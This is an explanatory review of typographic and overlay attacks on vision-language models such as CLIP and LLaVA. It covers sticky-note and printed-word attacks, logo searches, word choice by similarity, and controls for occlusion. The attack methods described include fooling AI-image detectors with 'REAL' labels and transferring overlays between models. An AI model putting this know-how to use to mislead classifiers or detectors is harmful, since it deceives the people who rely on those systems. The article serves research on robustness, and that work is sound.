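# Robustness of vision-language models to overlaid text and visual artifacts

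## What is an overlaid artifact, and how does a vision-language model classify an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together so that it can relate one to the other. People use VLMs to sort photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. In many VLMs, a word, logo or symbol laid over a photograph can change the model's answer about what the photograph shows, even though the object in it is the same. Such an addition is called an overlay, or artifact.

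The first well-known case dates from March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced a VLM named CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put false labels on everyday objects. When they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack, which means adding the name of a wrong class to an image so that the model predicts that class. The attack takes "no more technology than pen and paper", according to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the work.

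A few labelled objects give little evidence of how often the trick works, so the team automated it by printing a word eight times at fixed positions on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one picture of a chihuahua, the model's top class was originally "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" printed over the dog, "pizza" scored 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

### Classification by similarity

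CLIP is a contrastive model, meaning that it scores how well an image matches each of several texts. It has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. At each step the encoders processed a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts. Training pushed up the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and pushed down that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $v$ and the text vector $t$:

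$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

To classify a photograph, the user writes one text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the text whose vector lies closest to the image's. This is zero-shot classification: nobody has to train the model on labelled examples of those classes. To get percentages, the program multiplies each similarity by a scale factor and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the code that OpenAI published as OpenAI's *CLIP* the scale is 100, so the probability of class $k$ is

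$$p_k = \frac{e^{100 s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100 s_j}}$$

The similarities are close together, but the factor of 100 turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. The sample run in OpenAI's code compares one image with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and returns probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. According to the formula, the similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog".

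The following example uses invented numbers of about that size to show the effect an overlay can have. It starts with a photograph of a dog and two class texts, and then the word "cat" is added to the photograph.

| | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Probability of dog | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.27 | 0.22 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| With the word "cat" added | 0.25 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

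In the top row the scaled scores are 27 and 22, and a lead of 5 gives "dog" $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. In the bottom row "cat" leads by 3, which gives it $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95.3%, even though the image still matches "dog" almost as well as before. If the similarity to "dog" had stayed at 0.27, "cat" would still have won with 73%. An overlay can therefore change the prediction without removing the evidence for the right class, by raising a wrong class slightly above it. The softmax then turns that small lead into what looks like confidence. The 95% only compares the two texts, so it doesn't measure how well either one describes the image.

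*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a test set of objects photographed next to handwritten sticky notes, gives a similar, real example of a clock beside a note with the word "taxi". The model assigned 12.4% to "clock" and 87.6% to "taxi". At a scale of 100, a difference in similarity of about 0.02 is enough to produce this split.

### Answering in words

Generative models, such as LLaVA or GPT-4o, instead feed image features to a language model, which replies in words. The vision encoder that produces these features is typically a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares called patches. It computes a vector for each patch, mixing in information from the other patches. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use a CLIP encoder with an input 336 pixels wide and patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. In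 LLaVA, a projection layer then converts the visual features into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, as *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains. The language model processes these vectors along with the user's question and generates the reply.

Because this procedure has no fixed list of class texts to score, researchers put the options in the question. Westerhoff and colleagues asked what entity the image depicts, offered "clock" as option (a) and "taxi" as option (b), and told the model to answer with only the letter. In their example, the model picks (a) when the note is blank and (b) when the note has "taxi" written on it. Since the experimenter gets only a letter, rather than the similarity for every class that a contrastive model gives, a small shift towards the wrong answer can't be seen unless it changes the model's choice.

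Generative models may cope better than contrastive ones. A contrastive model compresses the whole image into one vector before comparing it with any class name, whereas a language model can receive features from many patches and combine them with the wording of the question. Cheng and colleagues found that LLaVA could to some extent distinguish the printed word from the pictured object in images where CLIP, with the same encoder design, could not. But the two families often share an image encoder, and the language model depends on its output. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes CLIP encoders as the foundation of many generative models, and attributes the problem to irrelevant text that biases the encoder's output towards the meaning of the words.

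Patches do not cause the effect itself. Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a version of CLIP that uses a ResNet, an older type of network that slides small filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches.

### Opacity and area

An overlay can be a physical thing in front of the camera, like the label on the apple, or an edit to the finished image. Edits are easier to study because the experimenter controls them exactly. Let $x$ be the value of a pixel in the original image, $a$ the value of the overlay at the same spot, and $x'$ the result. Then

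$$x' = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)x \quad \text{inside the overlay}, \qquad x' = x \quad \text{outside it.}$$

$\alpha$ is the opacity. At $\alpha = 1$ the overlay replaces the photograph, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is invisible. Suppose a black letter (value 0) falls on a light grey pixel (value 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255). The pixel becomes 0 at full opacity, 100 at half opacity, and 180, a faint shadow, at an opacity of 0.1. In a colour image the same calculation applies to the red, green and blue values separately.

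This is the standard way to model a watermark. *WDNet* (2020), a method for removing watermarks, starts from the same equation and lets $\alpha$ vary from pixel to pixel, as it does in a logo with soft edges. The terminology is less consistent. "Transparency" should mean $1-\alpha$, but *Preventing Unauthorized AI Over-Analysis by Medical Image Adversarial Watermarking* (2023) uses the word for $\alpha$ itself. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) does the same, so a "transparency" of 1.0 there means a fully visible overlay.

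Rearranging the formula gives $x' - x = \alpha(a - x)$, so the change in a pixel depends on both the opacity and the contrast between the overlay and the image behind it. White letters on a white wall change nothing at any opacity. Two experiments with the same $\alpha$ may therefore have overlays that differ considerably in visibility, if one used black text on snow and the other used it on asphalt.

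Area fraction is the share of an image's pixels that lie inside the overlay. An image 224 pixels square has 50,176 pixels, so a logo 56 pixels square, with 3,136, has an area fraction of 6.25%. Halving the logo's width and height divides its area fraction by four. The medical watermarking paper scales a logo of 441 by 245 pixels to fit a 224-pixel image and gives area fractions of about 14%, 7% and 3.5% for scaling ratios of 1, 2 and 4, but its own formula, which divides both sides by the ratio, gives about 56%, 14% and 3.5%. Qraitem and colleagues set their overlays to a tenth of the "image size", which is an area fraction of 10% if they mean the image's area but 1% if they mean the length of each side.

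When someone prints a word directly onto a photograph, with no paper label behind it, one can measure its area by counting either the pixels in the letter strokes or all the pixels in the rectangle around them. For its automated attacks, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* counts every pixel that changed by any amount and calls the share "pixel cover". Pixel cover was between 7% and 8.4% for the four attacks in the paper's table. Rectangles around the same words would have covered more of the image.

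The formula leaves out shadows, viewing angle and uneven handwriting, so digital overlays may not be a good stand-in for physical ones. This matters for work such as *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which uses physical stickers to study typographic attacks on household robots. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the substitution by replacing the handwriting on each of their 1,162 sticky notes with the same word in a digital font. Among contrastive models that did well on the notes without words, the handwritten word misled the average model on about 359 photographs. The digital word misled it on 341 of those and on 154 others. Digital text is therefore a close proxy for handwriting with these models, though it misleads them somewhat more often. For generative models, the results match less closely on individual photographs. Handwriting misled them on roughly 325 photographs, and the digital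 word misled them on about 201 of those.

### Words, logos and symbols

Overlays differ in how much text they contain. Qraitem and colleagues, who collected theirs from images on the web, sorted them into three kinds with the help of text-recognition software. Their examples for the class "Japan", from a task in which the model guesses the country where someone took a photograph, show the range:

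- **Text:** the characters "J^P^N", which resemble the country's name without spelling it.
- **Graphic with text:** a logo containing the words "Japan Cloud".
- **Wordless symbol:** a red-and-white design, reminiscent of the national flag, with no legible text.

None of these is a typographic attack in the strict sense, which requires the name of the class, because the researchers removed any text that exactly matched a class name. "J^P^N" is non-matching text, meaning that it does not spell the class but still pushes the model towards it. The attacks of 2021 already included "trash" for the class "waste container", "meow" for "Siamese cat" and a row of dollar signs for "piggy bank". Goh's team found these by looking for neurons, single units inside CLIP, that respond to both words and pictures. Qraitem and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the gap when they say that earlier work looked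 only at exact class names. Their work adds a systematic search, and the logos and symbols.

### How overlays differ from adversarial noise

Researchers knew long before CLIP that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The usual method needs access to the inside of the model. *Pixels still beat text*, which tried both kinds of attack on CLIP, describes the procedure: take the probability of the class you want, compute its derivative with respect to every pixel, move the image a little in that direction, and repeat until the classification flips. In symbols, each step is

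$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\, p_c(x),$$

where $c$ is the wanted class and $\eta$ a small step size. The result is adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small labelled images, it was generally easy to turn one class into another this way, with pictures that looked much the same before and after.

An attacker can make an overlay without computing derivatives. Goh and colleagues remark that a six-year-old could carry out their attack, which can be done by writing "iPod" on a piece of paper. Qraitem and colleagues needed only to submit images to a model and look at its predictions. They attribute the effect of overlays to spurious correlations, which are links in the training data between a class and a feature that does not define the class. Adversarial noise, by contrast, is a pattern computed to disrupt a particular network.

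People can usually see an overlay and understand it. Someone who looks at the labelled apple reads "iPod" and still sees an apple. But conflicting words can still interfere. In the Stroop effect, a classic finding in psychology, people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP, which cannot take longer over a harder item, had a very high error rate when Goh and colleagues gave it such words to classify by colour.

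Visibility alone does not separate the two, though. An adversarial patch is a visible sticker, but its pattern comes from optimisation and means nothing to a viewer. An ordinary word becomes hard to see at low opacity. *Adv-watermark* (2020) falls in between. It overlays images with familiar university logos that look like plain watermarks, but adjusts their position and transparency to make a classifier fail.

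## How is the effect of an overlay measured apart from the part of the image it hides?

Pasting the word "cat" over a photograph of a dog adds text to the image and hides the pixels underneath. If a model then answers "cat", it may have followed the word, or the letters may have hidden the dog's face and left the model to guess. Comparing the model's answers before and after the change measures only the combined effect.

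*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) put a sticker with the name of a wrong class in the middle of ImageNet pictures, and the accuracy of ordinary models fell to 48.31%. The object is often in the middle, so a blank sticker might also have lowered accuracy. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) placed its large words so that they did not fully cover the main object, which helps, but a partly covered object is still harder to recognise than a whole one. A better solution is a control, a second altered image that hides the same pixels but has no misleading message.

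### Clean photographs as the baseline

Cheng and colleagues compared each altered image with its clean original. Their test set, TypoD, has four tasks, and in each one they printed a wrong answer on the image. The model then chose from lettered options. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on the smaller version of the set, which has 1,570 images:

| Task | Source of the images | Printed text | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
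|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | ImageNet | A random other class | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Naming colours | DAQUAR, Visual7W | A random wrong colour | 89.5% | 59.5% |
| Counting | CountBench, TallyQA | A random wrong number | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| Commonsense reasoning | A-OKVQA | One of the wrong options | 88.3% | 45.7% |

The team first used 76,930 images to test five font sizes, five levels of opacity, 23 colours and 16 positions in a four-by-four grid, varying one property at a time. They then chose fully opaque white letters 15 pixels high in the second row and second column, a setting that did a lot of damage. The drops in the table are therefore close to the worst that this range of styles could produce. They also include any harm from covering part of the image, because the comparison is with an image that has no overlay.

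The grid gives some indirect evidence. If words lowered accuracy mainly by hiding the object, a word in a corner should have little effect, because the object is rarely there. InstructBLIP, another generative model, scored 97.8% on object recognition without text and between 62.8% and 70.6% with it, depending on the cell. The corners were almost as harmful as the centre. Position mattered more for LLaVA-1.5, which scored 39.2% with the word in the worst cell, near the centre, and 63.4% with it in the bottom right corner. Even the corner word lowered its accuracy by 34 points, which hiding the object can hardly explain. The further 24-point drop near the centre could come from the word hiding the object or from its being more prominent there.

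*SceneTAP* (2024) reports a similar comparison. The average attack success rate for open-source models was 26.04% with no attack, 39.6% with text in the centre of the image and 38.08% with text in the margin. Moving the text from the centre to the margin reduced its effect by only about a ninth.

### Keeping the note and removing the word

Westerhoff and colleagues built a stricter control into SCAM, a set of photographs of objects beside handwritten notes. Nine people took the photographs, which cover 660 object labels and 206 words. The team made two altered copies of each one. For NoSCAM, they left the note blank by painting over the writing in the note's own colour. For SynthSCAM, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in digital type, in the colour of the original ink. The note hides the same part of the scene in all three versions, so any difference in accuracy must come from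 what is on the note.

On SCAM, OpenAI's ViT-L-14, a large version of CLIP, chose the right label for 99.14% of the photographs with blank notes and 40.14% of those with handwritten words. SCAM has no photographs without a note, so the blank note's exact effect can't be measured. But the blank note could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.86 percentage points, while adding a word lowered it by another 59.

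Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by the note covering the object. The model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word. If a blank note hid the object completely, the model would be right about half the time by chance, so covering alone cannot push accuracy far below 50%. ViT-L-14-336, a version that takes larger images, scored 33.85% with the handwritten words, which means it chose the written word over the object in about two photographs out of three.

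The two-way choice makes covering look more harmless than it might be elsewhere. A note that hides half of a clock might make it look like a pressure gauge, which is not an option in SCAM, but it will not make it look like a taxi. The notes also sit beside the objects rather than on top of them. With a thousand classes to choose from, even a blank sticker over the middle of an object could lower accuracy by much more than 0.86 points.

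### Handwritten and printed words

SynthSCAM also shows that printed words lower accuracy more than handwritten ones. Across 99 contrastive models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with printed ones. Both averages include 13 weak models, which got only 73% to 91% right on the blank notes and lost less than a point with either kind of word. Without them, the average drops would be about 30 and 42 points.

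Handwriting and print could have similar averages and still mislead the models on different photographs. The full counts from the photograph-by-photograph comparison, averaged across models, are below. The contrastive column covers only models that scored over 90% on blank notes.

| Which word misled the model? | Contrastive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 341 | 201 |
| Only the handwritten one | 18 | 124 |
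| Only the printed one | 154 | 96 |
| Neither | 648 | 741 |

For contrastive models, the two kinds of word either both succeeded or both failed on 85% of the photographs. Two unrelated attacks with these success rates would do so on only about 53%. On most of the other 15%, only the printed word succeeded.

For generative models, results matched on 81% of the photographs, compared with the 61% expected by chance. The mismatches for these models go in both directions, and print did less damage than handwriting for eight of the twelve. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are just as effective as real ones. That is about right for the overall success rate on generative models, but it overstates how well synthetic attacks show which photographs will fool them. For contrastive models, the conclusion overlooks a difference of ten points.

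### Text without a misleading meaning

Comparing a note that bears a word with a blank one doesn't isolate the effect of the word's meaning, because any writing might distract a model. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested this by editing the misleading text in 600 images, each paired with a question. Five of the edits kept the wording but changed its appearance, by blurring it, lowering its contrast, changing its font, rotating it or shrinking it. The other five changed or removed the meaning, by replacing the text with a vaguer word (such as "object" for "pen"), with meaningless characters or with a blank patch, by corrupting some of its letters, or by deleting it.

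Two generative models averaged 88.92% accuracy on the clean images and 57.08% with the misleading text. Changing the text's appearance raised accuracy only to 64.64%, and part of that gain may have come from blur and low contrast making the words harder to read. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.57%, recovering 29.5 of the 31.8 points lost, even though most of these edits left something in the same place. That leaves an average of 2.4 points for covering part of the image, clutter and all other side effects combined.

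In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) used random words as a control with newer models, which had to judge whether images were real or AI-generated. They printed text at the top of each image, either two unrelated words, such as "piano basket", or a label for the wrong verdict, such as "REAL" on an AI-generated image. With GPT-5.4 on the Ivy-Fake dataset, the random words flipped 6.67% of the correct verdicts on real images and 3.94% on AI-generated ones. The misleading labels flipped 32.92% and 45.16%, respectively, although a label like "REAL" is shorter than the random words and hides less of the image.

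Random words had a larger effect on Ivy-xDetector, a model trained for this task. They flipped 21.46% of its correct verdicts on AI-generated images, compared with 34.12% for the label, so well over half of the label's apparent success may be unrelated to its meaning. The same random words almost never made the model call a real image fake (0.19%). Any added text seems to push the model toward judging an image real, which neither the covering of the image nor the message would explain.

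Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, printing the correct label on 100 images that a model had misjudged. For Veritas++, another specialised detector, the correct label fixed 61% of the errors and random text fixed 15%. Hiding part of the image seems unlikely to explain that difference.

### Masking the region under the overlay

Painting out the writing on a note leaves a blank version for comparison, but a logo has no equivalent. Qraitem and colleagues needed a control that they could apply to a very large number of overlays of any kind. They started with about 87,000 artifacts from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. Their five tasks were classifying gender, age, smiling, aircraft and countries.

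The search for overlays that pushed a model towards a particular class began by pasting the artifacts at random positions on images of other classes, using ten images per class. It ranked the artifacts by how often the model switched to the target class, then looked for the best position for the top ones. With so many candidates, some will do well by luck, so the final success rate was measured on separate images. The results describe the most damaging overlays the search found, and a typical logo would have less effect.

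The control is a masking check. For each test image $x$ and overlay position $l$, they made a copy $x^{\neg l}$ in which a mask hides the region that the overlay would occupy. If the model no longer gave the right class $c$ for this copy, they discarded the image. Over the $N$ images that passed, the attack success rate for a target class $c^*$ is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^a) = c^* \;\wedge\; f(x_i^{\neg l}) = c\right],$$

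where $f$ is the model's prediction, $x_i^a$ is image $i$ with the overlay, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The second condition already holds for every image that passed the check, so in practice the formula gives the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class.

The check rules out covering part of the image as the sole cause of an error, but covering may still contribute. It can lower the image's similarity to the right class without changing the answer, and a message that would have been too weak by itself may then change the answer.

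A mask can also affect a model's predictions beyond the effect of hiding part of the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently in response to the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its predictions had little to do with the picture. A vision transformer was much less affected when they dropped the patches from its input instead of blacking them out.

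One small mask disrupts an image much less than scattered black squares do. When the mask alone confuses the model, Qraitem and colleagues discard an image they could have kept. The remaining images are probably the ones the model recognises most reliably, so they should be harder to attack. If so, the check makes the reported success rates slightly too low and does not exaggerate the effect of overlays.

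### Comparing scores between studies

The scores from these experiments can't be compared directly to see which overlay does the most harm, partly because the tests offer different numbers of options. An accuracy of 34% is worse than guessing in SCAM's two-way choice, where chance gives 50%, but better than guessing among four options, where chance gives 25%. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), the model chooses between the true class and a set of misleading ones, so the chance level depends on the size of that set. That test shuffles the options, and Westerhoff and colleagues varied whether the object was (a) or (b). This prevents a preference for one letter from distorting the result, but it doesn't make the chance levels equal.

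The number of options may also affect comparisons within a single study. Qraitem and colleagues found higher success rates for gender, age and smiling than for aircraft and countries, and they suggest this is because text often appears alongside people in web data. But gender and smiling each have only two options, so anything that lowers the score of the right class helps the attack. In a long list of countries, the target class also has to compete with many other wrong classes.

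Accuracy and attack success rate also count different errors. Suppose a model recognises all of 100 photographs. With an overlay, it gets 40 right, assigns 45 to the intended wrong class and assigns 15 to other classes. Accuracy has dropped by 60 points, but the attack success rate is 45%. If 20 photographs, including 13 of those 45, fail the masking check and are excluded, the success rate becomes 32 out of 80, or 40%. In SCAM the difference between the two measures mostly disappears, because the written word is the only wrong option. An accuracy of 40.14% there means a success rate of 59.86% over all the photographs.

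The choice of images matters most when a model is already bad at the task. Lee and colleagues calculated success rates only over images that the model had first judged correctly. Without any text, GPT-5.4 recognised just 48.72% of the AI-generated images in Ivy-Fake, so the label's success rate of 45.16% is about 22% of all the AI-generated images. In *SceneTAP*, by contrast, ordinary mistakes can look like successful attacks. The average "success" rate on open-ended questions was 47.19% without added text, and text in the centre of the image raised it only to 47.93%.

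## Do words, logos and wordless symbols mislead models to different degrees?

When Qraitem and colleagues tested all three kinds of overlay on the same tasks, plain text misled the models most often, followed by graphics that contain text and then wordless symbols. This ranking compares the most damaging examples of each kind, so a typical word and a typical logo may differ much less, or in a different way.

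### How the search worked

Companies often publish their logos as separate images, so a large collection of web pictures contains many ready-made overlays. The team used CLIP to find them in CC12M. They scored each picture by its similarity to short descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic" and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 images. In a random sample of 1,000, fewer than 2% were not graphics. Because CLIP selected the images, the set may favour graphics that CLIP recognises easily.

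The team then sorted the graphics with text-recognition software. According to Qraitem and colleagues' conference slides, the team took the plain-text overlays from the text in these graphics. They excluded exact class names, which probably influenced what they found. Text-recognition software often misreads stylised letters, and a filter for exact matches removes "Senior" but keeps "senors", which was one of the effective overlays for that class. The filter also keeps longer text that contains the class name, such as "Japan Cloud".

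To save compute, the team first ranked the artifacts by the share of images whose prediction each one flipped when placed at random positions, then looked for the best position only for those at the top. When the target is "smiling", ten images of the only other class, "frowning", are enough for the test. But 87,000 artifacts still require 870,000 predictions, and trying nine positions for each would require 7.8 million. With ten images, the share can only be a multiple of 10%, so many artifacts probably tied. However, the estimated success rates changed little when the team used more images.

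Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues report in *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that attacks usually worked best with the overlay in the middle of the top edge, where text reached a success rate of up to 70%. Position mattered less for wordless symbols. They suggest that models have learned to expect text at the top because headlines and watermarks often appear there. The masking check may also have contributed, because it probably discards the most images when the overlay is in the centre, where the object usually is, and the images that remain are the hardest to attack.

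### The ranking and its exceptions

Attack success rates reached about 90% in the final tests. Text also raised the model's confidence in the target class the most, and wordless symbols raised it the least. This is limited confirmation, because the softmax should make confidence rise wherever attacks succeed. Text also lost the least effectiveness when the team shrank or faded the overlays.

Combining text with a graphic, whether or not the graphic contained words, misled models more often than one overlay did, with success rates close to 100% in some cases. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that the models treat the two as reinforcing each other. That may be right, but two overlays would also do better than one without reinforcement. If text alone succeeds on 80% of images, a symbol alone succeeds on 50%, and they work independently, at least one succeeds on $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 90%. A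 pair also covers more of the image. A better test of reinforcement would compare a word and a symbol with two words or two symbols.

Artifacts found by searching on one model also misled others. The paper reports up to 90% effectiveness on a new model, with the largest drop for SigLIP, a contrastive model with a different training objective. An attacker could therefore search on a public model and use the results against another. The transfer also suggests that the overlays exploit associations common in web data, since a quirk of a single network should not transfer so well.

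The ranking combines five tasks, and overlays changed judgements about people more easily than judgements about aircraft or countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that this is because text often appears alongside people in web data, and because recognising an aircraft depends on fine visual details, which makes text less useful to the model. But the need for fine detail could also make the model easier to mislead. If two aircraft look alike, their scores should be close, and a small change should be enough to reverse their order.

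The number of options, which ranges from two for gender to 211 for countries, may matter more. But each task has the same number of options for every kind of overlay, while the gap between the tasks was especially large for text. This gives some support to the explanation from web data. Asking a model to choose between two countries would help separate the two explanations.

The order also changed in a test of image-to-text retrieval, where the model has to pick an image's caption from many, using Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Graphics with text succeeded 83.4% of the time, wordless symbols 63.8% and plain text 63.4%. One possible reason for plain text's lower score is that captions describe whole scenes, so a string that resembles a class name may not match any of them well, though it has an obvious target in a classification task. The supplement's two-sentence description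 of the experiment doesn't specify whether success meant retrieving a chosen wrong caption or any wrong one. The results still show that the order depends on the task, but they don't explain why.

### What the effective overlays have in common

Many of the top-ranked overlays have a recognisable connection with their class. The following table gives some of the team's examples, and its last column is partly based on their explanations.

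| Overlay | Class | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| "senors" | Senior | Spelling |
| "BING" | Boeing | Spelling |
| "KID" | Child | Meaning |
| "K-POP" | South Korea | Meaning |
| Logo with "Happy Bakery Cafe" | Smiling | Meaning of "happy" |
| Red-and-white designs | Japan | Colours of the flag |
| Brown logos | Brown hair | Colour |
| Medical symbols | Senior | Association with old age |
| Basketball team logos | Boeing | Unclear |

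The misspellings suggest that the models do not need to read a word correctly to respond to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a possible mechanism. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to a string of letters roughly according to how many letters must be added, removed or replaced to turn it into a particular string. "Senors" is two such edits from "senior", and "BING" is two from "Boeing". "Small", an effective overlay for "smiling", is four edits away. Qraitem and colleagues attribute its effect to the two words often occurring together, but their shared first two letters seem just as likely a reason.

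Labels that closely resemble a class name don't always mislead a model. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tested a range of labels on single images. When "Beetle" was written on an apple, CLIP answered "bee", the closest available class. But when they changed "Granny" to "Grannie" on another label, CLIP went back to classifying the image by the object pictured. A small spelling change can therefore stop an attack, even though a search through thousands of strings will find misspellings that succeed.

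Wordless symbols seem to mislead models through their colour and subject matter, much as text does through its spelling and meaning. The examples should be treated with some caution, because the team chose its explanations after seeing which overlays worked best. It suggests that basketball logos resemble Boeing because some have circular or wing-like shapes, but with so many logos, one could find a resemblance for almost any class. The colours of the Japanese flag are a more convincing link, although testing it would require recolouring the same designs to see whether the effect disappears.

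Some of the symbols also have a real connection to the class. One effective overlay for the class "Airbus" was the company's own logo, which appears on its aircraft, and a drawing of a moustache depicts something that many men have. These symbols still don't match the photograph underneath, but a model that associates them with the class has not necessarily learned a spurious correlation.

### Which words work best

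Differences among words can matter as much as differences between words, logos and symbols. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) tested 579 one-word ImageNet class names on an open-source version of CLIP. They printed each word in yellow, at the same eight positions that Goh's team had used, on the 30,940 images that the model had classified correctly. Some words made the model choose the written class on fewer than 5% of the images, and others on more than 20%. Style and position were the same for every word, so apart from differences in length, most of this variation must come from the word itself.

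The same word also worked better on some images than on others. Before adding any text, Wang's team measured the cosine similarity between the photograph and the word, using CLIP's two encoders. The higher it was, the more often the attack succeeded, for weak and strong words alike. This follows from how a contrastive model classifies. If the right class has similarity $s_c$ and the word's class has $s_w$, the overlay has to shift the difference between them by more than $s_c - s_w$. Suppose a dragonfly photograph scores 0.28 for "dragonfly", 0.25 for "damselfly" and 0.15 for "baseball". A word that shifts the difference by 0.05 in favour of its own class succeeds with "damselfly" but not with "baseball". (These numbers are invented.)

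To test choosing words by similarity, the team paired 579 images with the 579 words, using each word once. This raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing. Giving the words with the best average record to the images that CLIP recognised most confidently did about as well as random pairing. That second method improved faster when words could repeat up to ten times, because it could reuse the strongest ones, but choosing by similarity still worked better.

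CLIP sometimes treats two things as similar when a person would not. The method paired a dragonfly with "lycaenid", a type of butterfly, and a baseball with "ballplayer", and both pairings make sense. It also paired a pizza with "sidewinder", a snake, and this worked too. An attacker who chose words by common sense would probably have missed that pairing.

Words that CLIP rated as similar to the image also misled InstructBLIP, a generative model, more than random words did. InstructBLIP had to choose between the true class and the written one. With random words at the top of the image, its accuracy fell from 62% to 49%. With similar words, it fell from 63% to 39%. Accuracy without overlaid text was almost the same in both cases, which suggests that the larger drop was not simply due to similar words being harder answer options. Even without overlaid text, InstructBLIP was not very good at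 the task, since guessing would have produced 50%.

### Logos, dollar signs and red circles

The evidence on individual marks is more varied. In 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested dollar signs in the same way as several words, which makes the results useful for comparing symbols with words. The test used a simple classifier that the researchers had trained on CLIP's image features.

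| Printed text | Target class | Pixel cover | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The dollar signs had the lowest success rate, which fits the ranking, although "meow" was only ten points higher. Dollar signs are also typed characters, so they fall somewhere between words and symbols. OpenAI traced their effect to a "finance neuron" in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The word results show that the success rate also depends on the target class. "Shark" is part of the name of its class but still did much worse than "trash". ImageNet has several kinds of shark, so the word also supports classes that do not count as a success. The same applies to "meow" and ImageNet's various cat classes.

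The main evidence on logos comes from *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier toolkit by the team behind the web-artifact search. The team collected about 87,000 logos from CC12M, pasted each one in the top left corner of the test images, and kept the 50 that most often pushed CLIP towards a target class. One of the researchers then removed logos that depicted the target, such as a picture of a traffic light when the target was "traffic light". The remaining logos for this class often had the colours of a traffic light, and those for "iPod" often included the Apple logo.

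CLIP's overall accuracy on ImageNet fell as the number of corners with these logos rose from one to four. The precision of the target class, the share of images assigned to it that belonged there, came close to zero in some cases. Precision falls quickly when there are a thousand classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the logos made CLIP label a tenth of the other 49,950 images "traffic light", precision would be about 1% even if the model recognised every real traffic light.

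The team also looked for logos that made CLIP choose the negative adjective from pairs such as "innocent" and "criminal" for photographs of faces. The Adidas logo pushed it towards "greedy". In one of their tests, a single logo raised the rate of "greedy" by 40% and that of "cruel" by almost 60%. With four logos, the average rate for negative adjectives approached 100%. Logos chosen with LLaVA's image encoder also made LLaVA give more negative answers. These large effects are weaker evidence about recognition than the ImageNet results, because a face does not show whether someone is greedy. When nothing in the picture supports either answer, even a small influence from a logo may be enough to decide it.

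The effect grows as the number of logos rises from one to four, so a word and a logo together could mislead models more than either alone simply because there are two overlays, without any special interaction between text and graphics. *SLANT* doesn't isolate wordless symbols, though, because many logos contain a brand name or initials and the toolkit did not separate these from the rest.

Red circles are a clearer case, because they contain no text and hide very little. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) used them to help CLIP rather than mislead it. The researchers drew a red circle around one part of a bird at a time and had the model match the parts with their names. CLIP matched 46.5% correctly, compared with 15.8% when they cropped the image around the part and 8.2% by chance. It apparently treats the circle as a pointer, as a person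 would. Averaged over different sizes and colours, circles worked better than arrows, squares and crosses.

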